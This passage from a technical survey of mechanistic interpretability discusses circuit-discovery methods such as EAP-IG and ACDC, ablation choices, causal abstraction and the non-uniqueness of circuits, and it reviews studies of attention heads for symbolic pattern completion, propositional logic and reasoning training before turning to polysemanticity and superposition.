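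EAP can misjudge an edge's importance because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, while corrupting an edge may cause a large one. Suppose performance is $\min(z, 1)$, where $z$ is a single activation that is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting it lowers performance from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $z = 3$ is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging gradients along the way from one input to the other, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, has five steps:

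1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the output of every node.
2. Blend the two prompts' embeddings in $m$ steps, and compute the gradients for each blend. Five steps are usually enough.
3. Multiply the average gradient at $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$ to get the edge's score.
4. Build a circuit of the desired size from the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and drop any node left without an input or an output.
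5. Ablate everything else and measure the circuit's faithfulness.

In the example above, five steps sample the gradient at $z$ = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.2 and the estimated change in performance is (0 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.6. This understates the true change of −1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG circuits at least as faithful as EAP circuits. For subject–verb agreement, EAP found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it left out the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real activation patching soon passed 0.8.

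EAP-IG is fast, but its circuits can recover much less of a model's accuracy than those found by ACDC, a slower method. Makou and colleagues compared the two on a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79–99%. Extracting 75 circuits with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours.

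### The choice of ablation

All of these scores depend on what the researcher substitutes for the missing activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including the size of the units, the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges. They compared several well-known circuit studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

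Even replacing an activation with its average requires choosing which inputs to average over. In every IOI sentence one name appears twice, so an average over such sentences would still carry the information that some name is duplicated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, which keep the grammar but remove the duplication. Replacing activations with zeros can work better in special cases. When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the right circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted activations.

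Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the choice of replacement values leads researchers to the wrong circuit. They took pairs of circuits of equal size, determined which one better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, and checked whether a faithfulness score based on KL divergence ranked the same one higher. When they compared edited versions of the published Greater-Than circuit, the score ranked the worse one higher in 4.4% of pairs if they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts (*resampling*), and in 53.4% if they used zeros. In the pairs ranked wrongly with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by about 26 percentage points on average.

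Geng and colleagues blame what they call *context distortion*. The parts kept in the circuit receive inputs they would never get in the intact model, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work with those inputs. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 cases where the error persisted, the preference reversed in 96.

These error rates are imperfect because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better, which favors resampling over zeros and averages. They also compared a score for the whole output distribution with a measure of the model's answers, and the two can disagree without either being wrong. Still, resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 13–24% of pairs produced by real discovery algorithms. Zeros were not always the worst option. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions, averages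 gave the wrong ranking in 34% of pairs and zeros in 4%.

### Causal abstraction

A faithful subgraph shows where a computation happens, but researchers still have to work out what it computes. In *causal abstraction*, the researcher starts by proposing an algorithm with named intermediate values, then matches each value to part of the network and checks whether changing the value has the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

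For the word problems in the previous section, the proposed algorithm might be

$$o = \text{operation}(\text{story}), \qquad y = o(a, b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers. Cheng and colleagues' patches between problems were in effect a test of $o$. With 5 + 3 as the source problem and 11 − 7 as the base problem, putting the source's $o$ into the algorithm makes it return 18. If the network matches the algorithm, copying the activations that hold $o$ from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 18 too.

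Researchers call the swap an *interchange intervention*, and the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). If $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm and $h$ the activations matched to $o$, then for base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{o \leftarrow o(s)}(b)\big].$$

This test is stricter than finding a faithful subgraph. A faithful subgraph only has to reproduce the model's answers, which it can do without anyone understanding how it works. For an interchange intervention, researchers must predict a specific answer, often one that is wrong for both prompts, and their predictions must hold for every intermediate value in the algorithm.

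The test can also distinguish between algorithms that give identical answers. Suppose the model computes both the sum and the difference and then selects one. Replacing the difference with another value should then change the model's answers to subtraction problems but not to addition problems. If the model instead computes only the result it needs, it has no stored difference to replace when it solves an addition problem.

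The method requires the researcher to think of the right algorithm first, and nobody has a systematic way of doing that. The researcher also has to find the matching activations. *Distributed alignment search* can learn which directions to swap, but a more flexible search is more likely to succeed by accident. A high IIA also doesn't show what the unmatched activations do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that full causal abstraction would require accounting for those too.

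### Redundant paths and backup heads

Imagine again that two heads, A and B, both bring the verb to the last position, and that either is enough. Both feed one MLP block, which computes the answer. The model then behaves as follows:

| Parts kept | Does the model answer correctly? |
|---|---|
| A, B and the block | Yes |
| A and the block | Yes |
| B and the block | Yes |
| The block alone | No |
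| A and B without the block | No |

When two heads can do the same job, a researcher who ablates one head at a time will discard both, because the other head compensates each time. ACDC leaves the first head cut off while it tests the second, so the second becomes essential and ACDC keeps it. Which head it keeps depends on the order of the tests.

Two different circuits, A with the block and B with the block, now have a faithfulness of 1. Both also get a perfect 0 for completeness, because the remainder always lacks the block. Neither score shows that a head is missing. The subset test does, because removing A from both the first circuit and the model stops the circuit from working, while the model still works.

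Wang and colleagues found redundancy in the IOI circuit, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name instead. They named the eight with the strongest effect *backup name movers*. They suspect these heads exist because the model was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

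Heads A and B both work all the time, but the backup heads take on this role only after the ablation, so the experiment partly creates the mechanism it detects. Whether the backup heads belong in the circuit depends on how the circuit will be used. An explanation of how the intact model reaches "Mary" could leave them out, but someone trying to stop the model from reaching "Mary" would need to include them.

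### Counting explanations in toy networks

To find out how many explanations can pass the standard tests at once, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran each of its subgraphs as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. On average, they found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

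Starting from the algorithm did not yield a unique explanation either. The researchers took two different ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates with an IIA of 1. Both algorithms fitted the same network. After discarding redundant matches, the researchers were left with 159 perfect matches in total across the two algorithms.

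As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, perhaps because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. This leaves some hope that large language models are less ambiguous than these toy networks.

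The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the problem, since a subgraph only had to give the right outputs. Méloux and colleagues did not require completeness or minimality, so some of the circuits may omit redundant paths or contain useless neurons. Hanna and colleagues expect that a circuit that is both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique". But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and the 159 matches had already passed the stricter causal test.

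### Phantom specialization

Nobody can enumerate the circuits in a language model, but researchers can run the same search many times and compare the results. Counting shared parts is a poor way to compare them. For example, Hanna and colleagues found one circuit that names the country for a given capital and another that names the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"). Of all the nodes in the two circuits, 58% were in both. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% of the performance on categories.

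Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits for a single task do different things. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

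The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. Those for rarer tokens were larger in every model above 70M, and circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, though only very slightly. In the 1.4B model, the average overlap (the edges in both circuits divided by the edges in either) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. For two circuits of similar size, an overlap of 0.385 means that they share about 56% of their edges, so just drawing new tokens from the same band changed about 44% of the circuit.

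To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to those shared by all five. If the extra edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly in their own condition. In the 1.4B model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in their own condition and by 73 points in the others. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain in their own. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function *phantom specialization*.

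Removing any of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to below 0.5%. Each circuit therefore passed the usual test of necessity, yet the circuits differed widely. This is evidence against the idea that faithfulness and completeness together single out one circuit. The example of heads A and B suggests why. If all the circuits share the same indispensable core, removing any one of them will make the model fail, whatever else that circuit includes.

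A coarse test can also make a circuit look almost perfect because of connections that are not part of it. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit uses at least one of them. Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions under this rule and under a strict one that kept only those edges. In the 1.4B model, accuracy was about 12% under the strict rule and 85 points higher under the looser one. In the 70M model, the looser rule added 22 points.

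A search that finds no functional difference might be unable to detect one, so Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for the table. In all six, the same search procedure found circuits that overlapped little between rules (0.21, against 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule). The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

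The control shows that the method can detect a clean division of labour in a tiny model, but it may still miss subtler specialisation in a pretrained one. The main results contain some signs of such specialisation. Edges specific to a condition helped 2–3 points more in that condition. This advantage vanished with zero ablation, but the larger models also lost most of their accuracy, which left little to compare. Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In the 1.4B model, circuits for rarer tokens scored 92% on common ones, compared with 72% in the other direction. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger.

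They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between bands. At the best layer, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time in models above 70M. That layer was always late in the network, where the stream may already contain the answer. This is good evidence that the models store the answer the same way for rare and common tokens, but weaker evidence that they find it the same way.

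The study covers one family of models and two simple tasks, copying and (in a smaller replication) subject–verb agreement. Its circuits ignore token position, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and the difference would not show. The study also doesn't show that the models contain several complete pathways, because ACDC may just be choosing arbitrarily among edges that hardly matter.

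### Whether a circuit has to be unique

One could reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the model's behavior or lets someone change it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

This reply is convincing for the copying circuits. The edge lists differ, but the shared edges contain a well-known mechanism for copying sequences, and a researcher can report those edges and ignore the rest. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least three times and keeping the edges found in most runs.

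This approach works less well when the explanations disagree about the algorithm. The claim that a model first works out the operation and then applies it assumes that the model computes an intermediate value representing the operation. If an algorithm without that value fits the network equally well, the two-stage account is in doubt, even if both algorithms predict every answer. The researcher then needs an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different results. In the XOR network, the standard interchange interventions did not provide one.

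To control a model by switching a behaviour off, a researcher needs to find every route that can produce it. If they disable only one circuit, a redundant path or a backup head may produce the behaviour again. A high faithfulness score for one route doesn't rule out others.

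## Circuits built from attention heads

Attention heads are a convenient place to start looking for a reasoning circuit. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, and a head's attention weights show which positions it takes information from, so a researcher can guess its role and test the guess by patching. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this approach to explain how models continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. They named particular heads and described what each one passes on, which is more specific than the layer-level studies of word problems.

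### From tokens to variables and back

Their main experiments used Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and a third example with its last token missing. The tokens were random items from the model's vocabulary, each followed by a separator. The table shows three such prompts, without the separators.

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | To complete | Answer |
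|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB, same tokens | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| ABA, last pair swapped | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The model answers 95% of these problems correctly. It can't rely on familiar word associations, because the tokens have none, so it has to use the way the tokens repeat. Yang and colleagues propose that it does this in three steps:

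1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, act at the third token of each complete example. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the tokens match. It copies that token's place in the example (first) and leaves out its identity, which amounts to labelling the third token A. In an ABB example, the head attends to the second token and the label is B.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, act at the last position of the prompt. They attend to the third token of each complete example and copy its label, so the prediction at this point is "A".
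3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, use that label to find the A token of the incomplete example, "ks", and copy it towards the output.

The label works as a pointer: the model first settles which slot the answer is in, and then fetches whatever token is there.

To test this, the researchers had to distinguish heads that carry a label from heads that carry a token. The first two prompts in the table have the same answer, "ks", but it is A in one and B in the other. If a head carries only the token, copying its output from the ABB run into the ABA run should change nothing. If it carries the label, A becomes B and the model should answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. Cheng and colleagues used the same idea when they patched between word problems and made a model answer 18. The test for retrieval heads copies their output from the third prompt, which follows the same rule but has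 a different answer.

Yang and colleagues scored each patch by how much it raised the logit of the predicted answer relative to the logit of the original answer. This difference is the numerator of the patching score described earlier, so it doesn't run from 0 to 1.

Patching whole layers revealed three separate effects. Label patches worked in early layers at the third token of each example, and in middle layers at the last position. Token patches worked at the last position in later layers. The researchers then patched all 5,120 heads one by one and kept a small set of each type, whose scores were too high to be explained by chance. These heads also attended to the positions the account predicts, more sharply in the second example than in the first.

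They then compared each head's outputs across prompts. If a head carries labels, its outputs should be similar for every A, whatever the token, while if it carries tokens, they should be similar for every "ks", whatever its role. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each prediction.

| Heads | Label prediction | Token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
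| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The abstraction heads still pass on some information about the token. Even so, a linear probe predicted the label from the outputs of both abstraction and induction heads with about 98% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data.

The heads' internal representations match the proposed mechanism less closely. An abstraction head needs to compare tokens, so its keys should encode which token is present, but they followed the label prediction more closely (0.62, against 0.22 for tokens). The induction heads also worked more simply than their name suggests. With longer patterns such as AABA and ABCB, their queries and keys mostly encoded the position within an example, and only weakly the preceding label. Such a head can find the same position in earlier examples and read the label there, without following the labels that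 lead up to it.

The word "variable" is also ambiguous. With only two rules to choose from, "the missing token is an A" and "the rule is ABA" are the same piece of information, so the patches and probes can't be used to distinguish a head that represents a variable from one that represents a rule. Yang and colleagues' own comparison with *function vectors* makes this ambiguity more serious. A function vector summarizes the task shown in a prompt's examples. Certain heads produce these vectors, which can make a model perform the same task in another prompt. Heads that scored high for symbolic induction also tended to score high for producing function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). They had little in common (0.11) with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

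### How much of a circuit the heads make up

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, or heads chosen at random, they had to remove almost all of them to get this result. This is stronger evidence than Qu and Gomes had for their planning heads, because they made no same-layer comparison. The comparison is still lenient, because it uses heads that patching had already shown to do little.

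The heads are therefore necessary. Yang and colleagues also call them sufficient, meaning that patching them changes the answer as predicted. They did not test the heads on their own, so the circuit has no faithfulness score. They also did not patch the paths between heads. Instead, they infer from the order of the layers, the positions and the content of the outputs that the induction heads read what the abstraction heads write. This is plausible, but other components might also carry or transform the label along the way.

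MLP blocks matter more when the task requires more than copying. In another of the study's tasks, [i j k] becomes [i j l], and the model has to change [w x y] in the same way. Retrieval heads can fetch the "y", but the model also has to turn it into "z". The MLP blocks had most of their effect in layers after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model fetches the letter first and then computes its successor. If so, the attention heads handle the abstraction and the lookup, while the MLP blocks do the calculation, and the study treats each of those blocks as a single unit.

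The stages appeared in the same order in these letter problems and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, although some of the heads differed between tasks. Yang and colleagues also tested 12 more models on ABA and ABB. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, did almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three types of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had significant induction and retrieval heads, but very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. This fits the idea that abstraction heads are needed, but the GPT-2 models are also older and differ from the others in many other ways.

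A model may also contain the circuit before it can use it reliably. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. The circuit was detectable and functional well before accuracy was high, and the causal contribution of single heads grew up to eightfold from one example to ten. With no examples, the model has no way to know the rule, but patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. With one example, patching raised it from 17% to 88%. In a sister paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel adds that patches of the induction stage work even between prompts that share no tokens, so they cannot succeed by copying the answer across.

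### The same first stage with a different second stage

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied what makes a network develop this machinery. Webb had also worked on the earlier study. The pair trained small transformers from scratch, with the same 12-layer design as GPT-2 small, on prompts with one complete example and one incomplete one. The trained model had three symbol abstraction heads, all in the same early layer. These heads attended to the matching token and gave similar outputs for prompts that shared a rule, and patching them changed the model's answer.

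The model did not go on to use symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. Instead, Li and Webb describe a *rotation*. Suppose the incomplete example contains tokens with vectors $x_A$ and $x_B$. In a simplified version of their account, early layers store these in two separate subspaces (sets of directions) of the residual stream at the last position:

$$h = P x_A + Q x_B,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ place a vector in the first and second subspace. Suppose also that the output depends only on the second subspace. Under ABB, the model can leave $h$ alone, and the output will be the B token. Under ABA, it applies a quarter turn $R$ that carries the first subspace onto the second:

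$$R h = Q x_A - P x_B.$$

Now the A token is in the subspace that determines the output. Both candidates are in the residual stream from the start, and the rule determines which one the model outputs. This is closer to the "compute and select" explanation of word problems than to a pointer.

The main evidence comes from a probe trained on one rule and tested on the other. Li and Webb used the same two tokens in every incomplete example and varied which one came first. They trained the probe on ABA prompts to tell which token was the answer. The answer in those prompts is always the A token, so the probe could succeed by reading either the tokens' roles or the answer itself. In ABB prompts, the answer is the B token. Probes from layers 0–4 always went by role and chose the wrong token, while probes from layer 7 onwards always chose the right one. The switch took place in layers 5 and 6.

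This shows well enough that the stream's content changes from roles to an answer, but Li and Webb do not identify the heads or MLP blocks that must be writing the rotation into the stream. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the abstraction heads than for the rotation.

The comparison with Llama is also imperfect, because a model given a single example has no labels to combine across examples, and combining them is much of what symbolic induction heads do. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, would produce the missing heads, but they have not tested this. In any case, a researcher who finds abstraction heads in a new model can't assume it has the rest of the circuit, because two models can give the same answers and share a first stage but apply the rule differently.

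To compare many networks, Li and Webb used a *flip rate*, which is how often a model gave the answer for the opposite rule after they edited its residual stream. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. A high rate means that the model uses a representation of the rule that doesn't depend on the tokens.

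| What varied in training | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens that only ever play one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The low flip rate of the models trained on few examples is unsurprising, because they had memorised those examples and failed on new ones. The ten-rule models trained on patterns of five tokens, while the two-rule models trained on patterns of three, so it is hard to attribute the difference in their results to the number of rules alone.

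The last row shows most clearly that a model can appear to follow an abstract rule without using an abstract representation of it. When every token played only one role in training, models could learn which tokens were As and which were Bs. They did very well on new prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies still did well.

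The mechanism can also change during training. With small vocabularies, the flip rate was low when accuracy first reached 95% and rose sharply after much more training. A circuit found in one version of such a model could therefore fail to explain a later version with the same accuracy.

Li and Webb also altered the architecture. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they gave each position its own MLP weights, and when they made each head use the same matrix for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the usual comparison of queries with keys. They also removed attention and trained a plain network of MLP layers that received all the tokens at once. It reached 100% in all five runs.

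The plain network has no attention heads, so abstraction heads cannot be the only way to build this representation. But the flip rate reveals little about what the network does instead. It has no separate stream for the third token, so Li and Webb had to apply the change to its whole hidden state. They say that how the network implements the mechanism is an open question. The flip rate can establish that a model uses an abstract rule (the "use" rung of the ladder), but it cannot identify a circuit.

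### Two accounts of propositional logic

Logic problems require more steps than repeating a token, and researchers have tried to assign those steps to heads as well. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, used problems of this form:

- Rules: "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- Facts: A is true, B is false and D is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of C?

The model learns from the prompt's examples to begin its answer with the relevant fact, here "A is true". Hong and colleagues studied the moment just before it writes "A", by which point it must have chosen both the right rule and the right fact. Changing the question from C to E changes the correct first token from A to D, so they used this change as their main contrast for patching.

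In Gemma-2-9B, which got about 83% of these problems right, they found four families of heads:

- **Rule-locating heads** act at the "C" in the question. The clearest one puts over 85% of its attention on the "C" at the end of the matching rule.
- **Mover heads** carry this information to the colon before the answer.
- **Fact-processing heads** attend from the colon to the facts, and mainly to the relevant one.
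- **Decision heads** attend to the correct variable, "A".

The researchers patched queries, keys and values separately, which gives more detail than patching a head's output. For the main mover head, only the value mattered, because the head attends to the same place whatever the question is and only the content it copies changes. For the rule-locating heads, they also swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the correct answer. Patching in keys from the reordered prompt should make these heads attend to the wrong rule, and the model's answer did shift as predicted.

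Hong and colleagues also ran the sufficiency test that Yang and colleagues left out. They froze every head outside a 13-head circuit at the values it had for the other question. The circuit contains about 2% of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained, where 1 is the intact model's preference and −1 is an equally strong preference for the other question's answer. The last column converts the results to the faithfulness scale of the previous section, with the empty circuit as 0.

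| Heads left free | Preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Without mover heads | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | 0.02 |
| Without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.06 |
| None | −1.0 | 0 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that every family of attention heads is critical. The rule-locating and decision heads clearly are, but more than half of the effect remains without the fact-processing heads.

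The full circuit that scored 0.97 consisted of 13 heads and every MLP block in the model. The researchers did not freeze the MLP blocks, because these don't move information between positions. Patching single blocks had little effect, except for the one in the first layer, but the blocks may together perform part of the computation that none performs alone.

The contrast also covers only part of the computation. A token's activations depend only on the tokens up to that point, so everything before the "C" or "E" in the question is identical in the two runs, and freezing heads there changes nothing. If the model had already computed something about the rules and facts, that result would remain available in this test even if the circuit left out the heads that produced it.

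That is relevant to another of their conclusions, that these models are "lazy" and do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. The researchers also trained small three-layer transformers on the task, which solved it almost perfectly. Unlike the pretrained models, these combined the steps in the same components, and a partial answer was already readable in the second layer. As with the rotation, training a small model on a task did not reproduce the mechanism of a large pretrained one.

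Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for an organisation that holds more widely. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen3 models on 11 rules of logic, with one or two steps of inference. In a typical prompt, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model has to say whether C is true.

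Chen and colleagues replaced the activations of one part of the prompt at a time with an average. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the final query in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text. They then sorted heads by their attention patterns. *Splitting heads* attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, *transmission heads* gather information at the end of each part, and *fact-retrieval heads* attend back to the words "True" and "False".

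The two studies divide up the work differently:

| Step | Hong and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant rule | Rule-locating heads | No specific heads |
| Move information | Mover heads, from the question to the answer position | Transmission heads, to the end of each part |
| Read the facts | Fact-processing heads, after the question | Early layers, then fact-retrieval heads |
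| Produce the answer | Decision heads | Late layers, no specific heads |
| MLP blocks | Small role, except in the first layer | Important, but function unknown |

The tasks probably explain much of this. Hong and colleagues' prompts contain a second rule as a distraction, so the model has to find the right one, while the typical prompt above has only one expression. The answer to Hong and colleagues' prompts is also a variable already in the prompt, which an attention head can copy. In Chen and colleagues' task, the model has to evaluate "not A or not B". Attention can bring the truth values together, but the logical operation may well happen in MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues say they know when these blocks matter but not what the blocks compute.

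The studies are harder to reconcile on laziness. When the facts came first, Chen and colleagues could restore the right answer by patching middle-layer activations at the last token of the expression. That token comes before the query, so the model had already gathered information relevant to the answer from the facts. It may have evaluated the expression or only collected the truth values. Perhaps models start early when there is one expression to evaluate and wait when there are several rules, but neither study tests this.

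Chen and colleagues' head types also hold up less well outside the Qwen models. In Qwen3-14B, removing the top 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered the probability of the right answer, relative to the wrong one, by 0.74. Removing 64 transmission heads lowered it by 0.72 and 64 splitting heads by 0.39, while removing 64 other heads at random made almost no difference. In Llama, removing eight heads of any type had nearly the same effect, so the roles were not clearly separate. Mistral did badly even when the removed heads were random. The stages therefore generalise better than the heads that supposedly carry them out. Chen and colleagues analysed only prompts that a model got right in both versions. These were about 75% of the prompts for the Qwen models with the facts first, but only 35–40% for Llama and Mistral.

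Hong and colleagues found differences even within one model family. The larger Gemma-2-27B has the same four types of head as the smaller model, plus heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". Some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly rather than through the decision heads. But the team had tested the smaller model only on "or" problems, so the extra heads may reflect the wider task as well as the larger model.

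### Heads that appear in reasoning training

The models in these studies answered immediately or wrote a short proof. Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for the heads that this training brings into use. They built circuits with EAP-IG before and after training and called a head *emergent* if it appeared only in the later circuit.

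The pattern depended on the training method. When a model learned by imitating written solutions, many heads joined the circuit and most of them stayed. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about half appeared within the first 100 training steps. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, fewer heads joined, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

It's less clear that these are reasoning heads. To find a circuit, Park and colleagues contrasted the opening words of the trained model's answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the more formal openings of the original model. Heads that respond to this contrast may control the style of the answer and have little to do with solving the problem. Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches on a single model can return quite different edges, so a head that appears in only one of two circuits has not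 necessarily changed its role.

Park and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the heads from two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. For comparison, they also removed heads found only in the original model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC.

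| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Original model only | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem. On AMC, removing heads from the original model's circuit hurt performance more than removing the emergent ones. The larger model solved four more AIME problems without its emergent heads. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the new heads are unimportant to the model or even interfere with its reasoning.

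Removing about ten of the heads that emerged when Qwen2.5-Math imitated solutions had a much larger effect and often brought scores close to zero. But removing the TriviaQA heads did the same to the smaller DeepSeek model, so such a collapse can also mean that the model has lost something it needs for every task.

Park and colleagues also scaled the outputs of heads that emerged under GRPO, this time in the model as it was before that training. On MATH, another set of competition problems, multiplying the outputs by 1.3 raised the model's score from 56 to 60, and halving them raised it from 56 to 63. If the heads simply carried out a step that these problems need, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

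## Polysemantic neurons, and whether neurons can serve as units

Studies of attention heads have mostly treated each MLP block as a single unit, even where the blocks seem to do the calculating. To see how a block turns "y" into "z", or 5 and 3 into 8, a researcher has to examine smaller units inside it. The obvious choice is the neuron, of which Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752.

For several years, most circuit researchers avoided using neurons as units because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, a property called *polysemanticity*. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the best-known example, from an image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

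### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that the inputs activating a neuron have no apparent common theme. Superposition is one explanation for it. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, the features' directions overlap and some neurons must respond to several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two terms as synonyms, because neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition.

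Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, French text and dates, with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$. The neurons' activations are

$$n_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both neurons respond to French and to dates, so both look polysemantic. But the two features have perpendicular directions and fit into two dimensions. They don't line up with the neurons, and a rotation would separate them. For example, $(n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ gives back exactly $x_1$. The same post mentions two other possibilities: a feature may have a nonlinear form that no single direction captures, or the network may represent information in a way that doesn't break down into separate features.

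A researcher who suspects superposition needs more than a rotation, because there are more features to find than there are neurons.
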